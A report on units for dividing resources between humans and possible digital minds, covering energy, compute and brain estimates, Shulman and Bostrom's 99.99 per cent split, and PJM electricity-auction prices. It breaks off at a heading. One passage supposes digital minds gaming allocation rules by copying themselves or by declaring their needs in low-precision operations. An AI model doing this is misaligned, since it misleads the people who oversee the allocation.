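# A common measure for dividing resources between humans and digital minds: money, energy, computation, matter and time

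## Why a division between humans and digital minds needs a unit

A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that count morally, because it might suffer, enjoy things, or want its plans to succeed. Whether any existing system is one is an open question. If some digital minds come to exist and have claims on the world's resources, as people do, someone will have to decide what each side gets. Even an equal split can't be carried out without specifying what to divide and how to measure it.

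Humans need food, land and housing, while a digital mind would need processors, memory and electricity. Resources have to be divided between them because these different goods depend on some of the same inputs. A field can grow wheat or carry solar panels, and a power station can heat flats or supply a data centre. When more for one side leaves less for the other, a fair division needs a common unit for adding up each side's goods, so that a bundle of bread and floor space can be compared with a bundle of processors and electricity. This unit is called a *resource measure*.

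How resources are divided depends on what is counted. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a tax-funded universal basic income that fast-copying populations of digital minds can claim on the same terms as people. If everyone gets an equal stipend, the payment shrinks as the population grows, until it falls below what keeps a human alive and approaches the smaller sum that keeps a digital mind running. If the government instead rations the money so that everyone benefits equally, most of it goes to the digital minds with low living costs, because the sum that keeps a person alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

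The equal stipend gives everyone the same resources, and each makes what they can of them. The equal-benefit stipend divides *welfare*, meaning how well each life goes, and hands out whatever resources that takes. The results could differ greatly if some digital minds turn out to be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Dividing welfare also requires a scale that covers both a person's well-being and a machine's, and there is no agreed one. Preferences do not supply it because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, one can stretch or shift an agent's utility function without changing any of its choices, so the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences. They also leave open whether welfare grows faster or slower than resource use as minds get bigger, which determines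 whether a welfare-maximiser should build a few giant minds or a vast number of tiny ones. Resources can be divided without settling any of this, but equal amounts may lead to very unequal welfare.

### Joules, operations and bits

Energy is measured in joules, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Food energy and electrical energy can both be measured in joules, so energy is an obvious candidate for a common unit. *Compute*, the capacity to calculate, is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The total amount of calculation is measured in FLOP, and its speed in FLOP/s.

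Humans and digital minds use up *free energy*, the part of a system's energy that can do work, but not energy itself. A person who eats 100 watts' worth of food gives off about 100 watts of heat, and a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into warm air. The air in a room at an even temperature contains plenty of energy, but no engine can run on it because there is no colder place for the heat to flow to. For a system at constant temperature T, the free energy is U − TS, where U is the total energy and S is the entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what one knows about the system.

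Computation has a minimum cost in the same currency. The physicist Rolf Landauer described it in 1961. To erase a bit is to force a memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 into one known state. This halves the number of states open to the cell and so lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must take up at least that much, and they take it up as heat:

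E = kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), the *Landauer limit* is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits, a figure that appears in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a single-author preprint on how much machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support. Present hardware performs about 10^12 FLOP per joule. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since one FLOP involves many bit operations, but the gap is enormous under any conversion.

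A related quantity, *negentropy*, measures how far a system's entropy is below its maximum. Dividing it by k ln 2 gives the number of bits that the system can be used to erase. For example, a memory of a million cells, all known to hold 0, has a million bits of negentropy. It can absorb a million bits of disorder from elsewhere, after which it is full of noise and can't be used to erase any more. At temperature T, one bit of negentropy is equivalent to kT ln 2 joules of free energy, so anyone who knows the temperature can convert between the two.

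The distinction between stocks and flows applies to all these units. A *stock* is an amount that its owner can keep and use at any time, such as the joules in a barrel of oil. A *flow* is a rate that goes to waste if nobody uses it, such as the watts of sunlight falling on a roof. Processors are like flows in this respect, because nobody can recover a chip's idle hours. Promises of a stock and of a flow can sound alike but mean very different things. A one-off grant of 10^12 joules would supply a steady 10 kilowatts for a little over three years, or 100 watts for more than three centuries.

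### The reference pair

Units are easier to compare when each is applied to the same two claimants, a human and a digital mind with fixed needs. This example and its arithmetic are original to this report, though most of the inputs come from published estimates.

A person eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 8.4 million joules, which averages 97 watts, or roughly 100. But food is a small part of the energy that supports a person's life. Sharma puts the world's primary energy use (fuel, hydropower and other sources, measured before conversion into electricity or motion) at about 2.0 × 10^13 watts. Divided among 8.1 billion people, that is 2.5 kilowatts each, about twenty-five times the energy in food. This average includes steelworks, aeroplanes and data centres, which account for only about 0.24 per cent of the total, and actual use is very unequal between people.

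The digital mind is assumed to need 10^16 FLOP/s and to run all day at the pace of human thought. Sharma's working figure for 2026 hardware is 10^12 FLOP per joule, well below the chipmakers' peak ratings because real workloads lose energy to moving data, cooling and idle time. At that efficiency, the mind draws 10 kilowatts. Estimates of the compute in a human brain run from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which gives a range of 1 to 100 kilowatts. The efficiency figure is also uncertain. Sharma reports between 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP per joule for large-scale use of current chips, and the upper end would reduce the central estimate to 1 kilowatt.

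So the digital mind needs a hundred times the human's food energy and four times the human's share of primary energy. The second ratio somewhat understates the machine's energy use, because its 10 kilowatts are electricity, and a power station that burns fuel uses more energy than it sends out. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If every person had one such digital mind, the machines would draw about four times the energy that the whole world now uses.

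Now suppose the two have 10 kilowatts to share. If they get equal joules, each receives 5 kilowatts. The human then uses energy at twice the world average rate, while the digital mind can run only half the time, or at half speed. If each instead gets the same fraction of what it needs, the human receives 2 kilowatts and the digital mind 8, and both are one fifth short. Both divisions can be measured in joules, but the measurement doesn't determine which rule to use.

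Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds, given enough hardware, could think thousands of times faster than people. They cite an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that costs would at first rise roughly in proportion to speed. On that assumption, a mind that draws 10 kilowatts at human speed would draw 20 at double speed and live two subjective years in each calendar year. Its energy use would stay the same per subjective year but double per calendar year, so a rule that allocates power has to specify which kind of year it uses.

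### How much compute is a brain?

A *brain-equivalent* is 10^16 FLOP/s, a rough yardstick for the compute of one human brain. It does not imply that a machine with that much compute is a mind. Estimates vary by a factor of a hundred or more because brains do not perform floating-point operations, and the result depends on which events in the brain are counted as operations. Counting only the electrical spikes that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons, gives the lowest estimates. Adding the processing in a neuron's branches before it fires, and then the slower chemical signalling and the activity of non-neuronal cells called glia, raises the total by orders of magnitude. Sharma's preprint uses the middle of the range and treats any count of brain-equivalents as accurate to within a factor of ten at best. At one point it extends the top of the range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

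The fullest treatment asks a slightly different question. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts for the funder Open Philanthropy on how much compute would suffice to perform the brain's tasks, whatever method the machine used. He worked from four directions:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does
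- scaling up from a part of the brain, such as the retina or visual cortex, whose function artificial systems can already approximate
- using the brain's energy budget and Landauer's limit to set a ceiling
- inferring computation from the brain's internal communication bandwidth, which he discussed only briefly

Carlsmith gave the mechanistic estimates the most weight, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, and put less than a 10 per cent chance on needing more than 10^21. He was firm that these estimates don't identify a single number equivalent to the brain, since the method that needs the least computation may work very differently from a brain.

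Part of the disagreement is about where the burden of proof lies. Some neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed start with simple models of neurons that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the full biophysical complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Neither camp can easily refute the other at present. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

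Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used such numbers to estimate how many digital minds there might be. One of the report's two methods projects the world's total capacity in AI chips, assumes some fraction of it runs digital minds, and divides by the compute one mind needs, which is hard to estimate. Shiller takes 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole human brain from Carlsmith, suggests 10^14 for the parts of the brain that serve cognition, and also tries 1.4 × 10^12, roughly what Llama-2 7B, a small language model released in 2023, needs to process a hundred tokens (short chunks of text) per second.

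The choice of benchmark changes the estimated number of digital minds about seven hundredfold. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050, one ten-thousandth of world computing capacity could run about 3 million minds on the whole-brain benchmark, or about 2.3 billion on the language-model benchmark. Shiller calls the results tentative, and defines a digital mind by observable traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, without claiming that anything with those traits is conscious. The figures are very loose forecasts, but they are alarming for a rule that gives a set amount to each mind, because the number of claimants depends on how much computation counts as one mind, and nobody knows how to settle that.

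The same benchmarks, converted to power at 10^12 FLOP per joule, give very different versions of the digital half of the pair:

| Benchmark for one digital mind | FLOP/s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model (Shiller) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.4 W |
| Low end of the plausible range (Carlsmith) | 10^13 | 10 W |
| Parts of the brain that serve cognition (Shiller) | 10^14 | 100 W |
| Whole brain (Carlsmith, Shiller) | 10^15 | 1 kW |
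| Whole brain, central value (Sharma); the reference digital mind | 10^16 | 10 kW |
| Whole brain, high value (Sharma) | 10^17 | 100 kW |

In the third row, the digital mind uses exactly as much energy as the human gets from food. The reference pair uses the whole-brain range of 1 to 100 kilowatts, but readers who find the smaller benchmarks more convincing can expect many of the comparisons to reverse.

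### Four tests for a unit

First, a good resource measure should cover all the contested goods. FLOP can't measure bread, or even everything a digital mind needs. Carlsmith stresses that a machine's arithmetic units sit idle if it is short of memory or can't move data fast enough, and Sharma estimates the human brain's storage at about 10^15 bytes. A FLOP count leaves out memory, storage and data transfer. Joules cover more, since growing food and running chips both take energy, but they are a poor measure of land, which people need for reasons other than the sunlight that falls on it.

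The unit should also stay fixed as technology changes, or a share that was fair on the day of the agreement will drift. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a future in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If the human uses the reference pair's 2.5 kilowatts, each of those minds runs on about 21 watts, which is close to the power of a human brain and about 1/500 of what the reference digital mind draws on 2026 hardware. If the agreement had used "what one digital mind needs" as its unit, that unit would have shrunk by the same factor.

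A unit for judging whether humans received a fair share should not itself depend on how resources were divided, and this is harder to secure. Market prices depend on who holds the income. If digital minds hold most of it, they will bid up the price of electricity, and if humans do, they will bid up the price of houses with gardens. The same bundle of goods can therefore make up 40 per cent of total value under one distribution of income and 60 per cent under the other. A unit based on average consumption has the same fault, since the average changes with the division.

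Last, the unit should resist gaming. Two kinds of gaming matter most here, and one is copying, which is easy for software. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop the rich from winning elections with what they call "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share one vote with all the copies. Likewise, if the unit for dividing resources is one mind's upkeep, a digital mind that splits into ten multiplies its claim by ten. If the unit is the kilowatt, ten copies that share 10 kilowatts use exactly as much as one mind using 10 kilowatts. The choice of unit is not enough by itself, though, because a rule that grants 10 kilowatts *per head* encourages copying even if it measures the kilowatts accurately.

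Relabelling is possible because an operation counts as one FLOP whatever the precision of the numbers, and chips can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter and less precise. Shiller lists the peak ratings of Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip that draws 1,000 watts: 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, 4.5 × 10^15 with 16-bit, 9 × 10^15 with 8-bit and 1.8 × 10^16 with 4-bit. By the 4-bit figure, one chip is more than enough for the reference digital mind, while by the 32-bit figure the same mind needs five. A claimant who wanted a larger allowance would declare its needs in 4-bit operations and its existing hardware in 32-bit ones.

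## The 99.99 per cent proposal: shares of a total that nobody has defined

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, and they expect both sides to do extremely well. Their reasoning is better than the numbers make it sound, but they never specify the total that the percentages refer to. On one reading of "resources", the human share is too small to feed anyone, while on another it gives each living person about a quarter of the energy that the whole world uses today.

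### Why digital minds might have the stronger claim

The proposal responds to an old objection to utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximize total welfare. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so utilitarians would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom think such beings could be created on computers, but they call them "super-beneficiaries" because they find Nozick's term pejorative.

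Low living costs are the simplest route. The hardware for a digital mind is expected to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body, and such a mind would not need a house, fall ill or grow old. Copying is another route. Firms can keep building hardware as long as the new minds earn enough to pay for it, so growth that would take a human population centuries could happen within part of one lifetime. This growth might continue until a mind's wage only just covered its running costs, and a human might not be able to live on that wage.

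Firms would also have reason to delete older minds whenever a better version came out. Many digital minds could therefore die very young despite being able to live for a long time. Shulman and Bostrom think this might give such minds an especially strong claim to resources.

Other routes depend on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, engineers could leave out the boredom and satiety that limit human enjoyment. If it is getting what one wants, they could build a mind that wants only for a particular red button to be pressed once, or for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars. Such a mind could be satisfied with almost no resources, so a digital mind's needs are partly a design choice. Some critics go further and question whether it makes sense to pay digital minds a share at all, since an AI successfully built to have no goals beyond serving its makers would have nothing of its own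 to spend the money on.

David Mathers, who wrote *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (2022) for the research firm Arb, published his criticisms separately on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. He argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claim that digital minds will be numerous with the claim that they will be super-beneficiaries. Being a super-beneficiary depends on individual efficiency, and large numbers of digital minds are no evidence that any one of them is efficient. He is right about the definition, but large numbers alone are enough to cause problems for any rule that divides resources per head.

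### The basic-income dilemma

Suppose a world government shared out all of today's energy equally. If only humans received shares, each would get 2.5 kilowatts. Once digital minds outnumbered people by about twenty-four to one, each share would fall to 100 watts, roughly the energy in a person's food. That would be about seventy times the 1.4 watts needed by a digital mind on the small-language-model benchmark. The reference digital mind needs 10 kilowatts, so even the original 2.5 kilowatts would cover only a quarter of its needs.

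If a human uses 2.5 kilowatts, a digital mind would have to run on about 7 watts for an equal-benefit stipend to support it for a year on the energy a human uses in a day. Chips would have to become roughly 1,500 times more efficient before the reference digital mind could do that. For now, it uses more energy than a human, so an equal-benefit rule that counted only energy would favour humans.

Mathers makes the related complaint that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence for cheap digital subsistence beyond the falling price of hardware. Digital subsistence is already cheap on the smallest benchmarks, but far from cheap on the whole-brain ones.

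He also argues that fairness does not require equal stipends. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people regard this as discrimination. By the same reasoning, a state could pay humans more because they need more. This seems correct for a fixed population, but the money for need-based stipends still runs out if the number of claimants grows without limit.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that some combination of privileges for humans and limits on copying would be necessary. They defend the limits by imagining that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would then probably ration births or make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs, so similar rules for digital minds need not be unfair.

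### The three policies

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, would consider the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. The paper suggests that, from an ordinary human point of view, the split may be over 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude richer.

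The case for compromise is strongest before anyone knows who will prevail, because each side can then give up a little of its best outcome to greatly reduce its chance of ending up with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom also see the split as a hedge against moral error and a way to respect people who disagree about ethics. The bargain doesn't depend on digital minds having welfare, since an AI that cared only about making paperclips would lose almost nothing by leaving humans one ten-thousandth of the universe.

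They don't derive the figure of 0.01 per cent, but a formula can produce it. Some philosophers defend a human share by valuing welfare group by group, with extra welfare counting for less the more a group already has. Suppose the value of a group's welfare grows as its square root, and digital minds get *k* times as much welfare as humans from each unit of resources. If humans receive a fraction *x*, the total value is

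√(k(1 − x)) + √x

which is greatest when x = 1/(1 + k). Humans should get 0.01 per cent if *k* is about 10,000. If value grows as the logarithm of welfare instead, the best split is half and half whatever *k* is.

*k* is welfare *per unit of resource*, so nobody can calculate it without first choosing a unit. Measured in joules, *k* is 1/4 on 2026 hardware if a year of life is equally good for the human and the reference digital mind, and the human gets 80 per cent. If a month of one human's energy could run ten digital minds for a year, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, *k* would be 120 and humans would get 0.8 per cent. Measuring in square metres of land would give another answer.

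### What 0.01 per cent would buy

The obvious first candidate for the total is the energy the world uses now. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), total supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) in 2025, an average of about 1.9 × 10^13 watts. One ten-thousandth of that, shared among 8.1 billion people, is about a quarter of a watt each, and a person needs about 400 times as much in food alone.

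For the human share to match the power people use today, the total would have to be 10,000 times that amount, or about 2 × 10^17 watts, slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Each person would then have 2.5 kilowatts, and the other 99.99 per cent would run about 2,500 reference digital minds per person. Shulman and Bostrom have a much richer future in mind, so this doesn't refute them, but a government that adopted the split too early would starve its citizens.

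The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If that is the total being divided, a 0.01 per cent share for humans gives each person 4.7 × 10^12 watts, nearly two billion times the average power use per person today. If the total is processor time, humans can use their 0.01 per cent to get food only if someone will accept processor time in exchange.

### Floors of a quadrillionth and 10 per cent

The split reappears in Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of claims that the two put forward "very tentatively" and are not ready to endorse officially. It adds some minimum levels for humans, with a weaker case for each as the demand rises:

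- Everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, with the option of developing into something beyond human.
- Everybody should have at least one quadrillionth (10^-15) of the total resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim on it.
- Present humanity should control a significant fraction, for example 10 per cent, of accessible natural resources and wealth, with a broad distribution.

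A fantastically good life is a level of welfare, which might take few resources or many. One quadrillionth of the total for each of 8.1 billion people adds up to 0.0008 per cent, about a twelfth of the 0.01 per cent left over in the 99.99 per cent proposal. The 10 per cent share is a thousand times that 0.01 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman also consider it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, since one might benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes. If they did count equally, a share fixed for humanity as a whole would leave much less for each living person, because the dead far outnumber the living.

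A quadrillionth sounds like nothing, but the accessible universe is large. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated how much matter a civilisation could reach as part of an attempt to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. Their proposed explanation is that advanced civilisations are waiting for a colder universe, in which each joule buys more computation. Their totals depend on how fast the civilisation's spacecraft travel, and they list planets, stars, gas and dark matter separately. One person's quadrillionth, converted into multiples of the Sun's mass, comes to:

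| Reach | Planets and other condensed matter | Those plus stars | Everything, including gas and dark matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supercluster of galaxies | 0.002 | 1.4 | 170 |
| Spacecraft at 50% of light speed | 3.8 | 2,600 | 320,000 |
| Spacecraft at 80% of light speed | 25 | 17,000 | 2.1 million |
| Spacecraft at 99% of light speed | 135 | 95,000 | 11 million |

Even the smallest entry is about twice the mass of Jupiter. At the widest reach, each person's share varies by a factor of about 85,000 depending on what counts as a resource.

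Mass is also a poor unit because it treats all matter alike. At the widest reach, dark matter makes up 85 per cent of the total, while planets and other condensed matter make up only 0.0012 per cent. All of that condensed matter would cover only about an eighth of humans' 0.01 per cent share. Dark matter could cover the whole share, but humans couldn't live on it. Sandberg and colleagues think dark matter might supply energy but could not serve as material for computers, so digital minds wouldn't want their share in it either.

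Location matters too. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total utilitarians do not care where or when good things happen, so their influence might mostly affect distant galaxies in the far future, and humans could keep what is nearby. Both sides could do better under such a deal than with equal percentages of everything, but measuring shares in kilograms wouldn't show this.

### Is the human share 90 per cent as good?

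Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain why humans would get 90 per cent of the benefit from 0.01 per cent of the resources. He guesses that they are relying on diminishing returns, meaning that extra resources help less once everyone is very well off. He is probably right, but the returns would have to diminish very fast for the claim to hold.

Suppose a person's welfare rises by one step each time their resources multiply by ten, starting from zero at the 100 watts that keep them fed. Giving up 99.99 per cent of their resources then lowers their welfare by four steps. To keep 90 per cent of their original welfare, they must have started at forty steps, or 10^42 watts. If humans had all of the Sun's output, each person would be at nearly fifteen steps, and giving up 99.99 per cent would leave them with 73 per cent of that welfare. Counting all the stars within the widest reach,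 as if every solar mass of them shone like the Sun, raises the figure to 88 per cent.

So even with a pool of cosmic size, ordinary diminishing returns of this kind fall slightly short. If welfare has a ceiling that people can reach with a tiny fraction of the total, the figure could be close to 100 per cent. Mathers notes that Bostrom himself, in the earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, doubted that more resources would stop mattering much, because people in such a world might have invented new ways of living well that use a lot of resources.

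### Keeping the bargain

Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be harder to maintain than to describe. Humans would be a small and slow-thinking minority, and a digital majority could vote to change the division. Bostrom and Shulman add that if wars and expropriations kept happening at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. Their suggested remedies include a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, and "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently.

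It may not be fair to hold digital minds to the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in such a world to minorities with expensive needs whom people already think it acceptable to protect, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison supports protecting humans but not guaranteeing them a percentage. People protect rhinos by giving them the land and guards they need, whatever fraction of national income that comes to. A similar guarantee for humans would be a fixed amount, enough to have fed people even before the economy grew ten-thousandfold.

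Shulman and Bostrom think the case would be stronger if the digital minds themselves endorsed the arrangement, although their makers might have to design them to do so. Parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient would face serious objections, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences with digital minds. The makers of a digital mind may have to choose its preferences, since there may be no natural default. They might also be able to add a preference for respecting humans without creating the inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer.

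A treaty bot would still need a definition of what to measure. A share of matter has a physical unit, even if the parties disagree about which matter counts, but ten per cent of "natural resources and wealth" has none, because wealth includes patents and software, which nobody can add to iron ore by weight. The usual way to add them up is by price.

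## Households and data centres in one electricity market: money as the exchange rate

Adding up goods by price makes money the measure of resources, and market prices become the exchange rate between the goods humans need and the goods digital minds need.

Nobody has yet seen people and digital minds bid for the same goods. The nearest example is the electricity market that PJM Interconnection runs for 67 million people in thirteen states and the District of Columbia, from New Jersey to Illinois. Homes and data centres there draw on the same power stations. The bidders are firms and their customers, not digital minds, but the market shows what happens to one group of consumers when another group arrives with different needs and far more money.

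### How the capacity auction sets a price

PJM runs a daily market for energy and also buys *capacity*, a promise that a power station will be available to run in a particular year. It normally holds the capacity auction about three years ahead, but the most recent one took place less than two years before the supply was due.

PJM forecasts the year's highest demand and adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short on only about one day in ten years. Power stations, and customers willing to cut their use when asked, then offer capacity at the lowest price they would accept. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops where supply meets the demand curve it has set. Every accepted seller gets the price at that point, even if it offered a much lower one. Each retail supplier then pays that price for its customers' share of demand.

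PJM draws the demand curve for capacity itself, in place of bids from customers. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, explain that most customers' tariffs shield them from shortage prices. These customers have no reason to use less when power is scarce, so their behaviour doesn't reveal what they would pay to avoid a blackout. The current curve starts at a price ceiling, which depends on the cost of building a new gas-fired plant, and stays there until PJM has 99 per cent of the capacity it wants. The price falls to half the ceiling at 101.5 per cent and to zero at 106 per cent.

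This curve is so steep that a small change in forecast demand can move the price from almost nothing to the maximum. The curve also means that the household side of the exchange rate comes from an engineering standard, the one-day-in-ten-years rule. Lahvis and colleagues note that this rule may provide more reliability than customers would choose to pay for.

### What data centres added to the bill

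PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of the last five auctions. The price is for one megawatt of capacity for one day:

| Year of supply (from June) | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought (MW) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 147,479 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 135,684 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 134,205 | $16.1 billion |
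| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 134,478 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 138,318 | $16.4 billion |

The price in PJM's auctions rose more than ninefold in a single round, and the last three auctions ended at a temporary cap. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had complained that the market was producing unjust rates, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted a settlement that limited the price to about $325. According to Power Magazine, PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap and got a price of $554.72 across the region and $776.69 around Chicago, which would have raised the total to about $29.7 billion. So the published exchange rate between money and electricity is partly set by political decisions.

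High prices have so far brought in very little new supply. The latest auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its target and attracted only 525 megawatts from new or upgraded plants. Developers face long waits for permits, grid connections and gas turbines, and because the auction fixes the price for only one year, they have little assurance about prices over the next twenty.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the effect of data centres by comparing each auction with a version that leaves out their demand. Lahvis and colleagues report that including data centres raised the total value of the 2026/27 auction by 82.1 per cent and the capacity bought by 0.7 per cent. That is about $7.3 billion for roughly 930 extra megawatts, or about 65 times the auction price per megawatt. Almost all the extra money went to power stations that would have sold their capacity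 anyway.

*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026), published in the trade publication Utility Dive, reports that the monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost to data centres. BTW Media gives the total for the last four auctions as $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 per cent. These figures measure how much data centres raised everyone's costs, not all of which they paid themselves.

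Two caveats apply to these figures. The journalist Phillips notes in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that the $6.3 billion was preliminary when the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, gave it, and that Bowring has argued for a separate data-centre auction. The method also assigns the whole increase to whoever came last. Removing a few million homes from the calculation instead would make the price collapse in the same way, so one could also blame the homes. The comparison can't settle whether it is fair for newcomers, which digital minds would always be, to bear the cost of scarcity.

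Some of the data centres may never be built, yet people can pay more for electricity because of them. Utilities in the region have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. Analysts at the bank Jefferies said that PJM might need only 630 megawatts from a special purchase of new capacity that it had planned at 6,800, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Consumer advocates from five states then asked FERC to delay the auction due to open on 9 December. The monitor warned that the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs, according to Phillips, in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*. PJM's board refused to delay it, arguing that the cap protects consumers and that the grid is already short of capacity.

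The effect on households is real but hard to isolate. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17 to 20 per cent in 2025. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, on the trade blog theenergynewsbeat, reports that the state's utility board called PJM's capacity prices the main cause of monthly increases of $22.67 to $28.02. In Maryland, the consumer advocate expected monthly bills in 2026/27 to rise by $2.50 for one utility's customers and fall by $3.36 for another's, after credits. PJM (2026) says that capacity is only part of the wholesale cost, and that suppliers with their own power stations or long-term contracts do not pay the auction price.

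The $16.4 billion for capacity works out to about $245 a year for each of the 67 million people, which covers offices and factories as well as homes. The reference digital mind draws 10 kilowatts around the clock, so its capacity alone would cost about $1,190 a year at the capped price, nearly five times the per-person figure.

### One megawatt, two prices

In January 2026, federal officials and the region's governors responded with the *Statement of Principles Regarding PJM* (White House National Energy Dominance Council, 2026). They urged PJM to hold a special auction by September that would guarantee new power stations fifteen years of revenue, and to charge the cost to data centres. The governors agreed to use their powers to have the cost charged to new data centres that had neither bought their own capacity nor agreed to switch off when power was short. The Department of Energy's *Building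 A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) valued the new plants at more than $15 billion.

JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary, noted that the pact does not legally bind PJM. The special auction missed its deadline. PJM's original plan divided the cost among suppliers in each zone, so households would have paid for part of it. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC approved only part of the plan because it was concerned about who would pay. On 29 October, PJM filed a revised plan that ties the charges to growth in large loads, and it proposed to start buying on 1 March 2027.

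If the pact works as intended, a new data centre and an existing household on the same street will pay different prices for the same megawatt. That is a sensible way to protect households, but it gives up the main attraction of money as a unit, that a dollar buys the same amount of electricity for everyone. PJM is also working on a way to let new data centres connect sooner if they accept less reliable service. A price difference would be easier to defend in that case because the two customers would be buying different things. An hour without heating in January could harm a family, whereas a computer can pause for an hour and resume, though it is unknown whether the pause would harm a digital mind running on it.

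### The price of compute

A digital mind would buy much of its electricity indirectly, by renting time on a chip. In 2025, cloud providers advertised Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that draws about 700 watts, for roughly two to three dollars an hour, down from about eight dollars in 2023. The data firm Silicon Data began publishing a daily index of H100 rents in 2025. Futures contracts can be settled against such an index, allowing a buyer to fix the price of next year's compute today, as airlines do with fuel.

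At PJM's capped price, the capacity to run one H100 costs just under a cent an hour, which is less than half a per cent of the chip's rent. Without the cap it would cost 1.6 cents. Energy adds a few cents more. A ninefold rise in the price of capacity therefore makes little difference to a company that rents out chips, but a household notices it. Companies running chips can ignore the price more easily than other buyers in any bidding contest for electricity.

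Most customers pay for AI by the token. Stanford University's *AI Index* estimated that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 in late 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. A promise in 2022 to give a digital mind a million GPT-3.5-level tokens a day would have been worth $7,300 a year at first and about $26 a year two years later.

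The cost of a finished task is a better guide than the price per token, because newer models often produce many more tokens before they answer. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on abstract visual puzzles, estimated that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model cost about $4,500 per puzzle in late 2024 and solved 88 per cent of them. A year later it tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 90.5 per cent at $11.64 each. The cost per solved puzzle fell from about $5,100 to $13.

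The price of bread did not fall in the same way. A fixed dollar income therefore buys about as much food as it did a year ago, but far more machine thought. If a human and a digital mind had been given the same fixed dollar income in 2024, their standards of living would soon have been quite different.

### The case for prices

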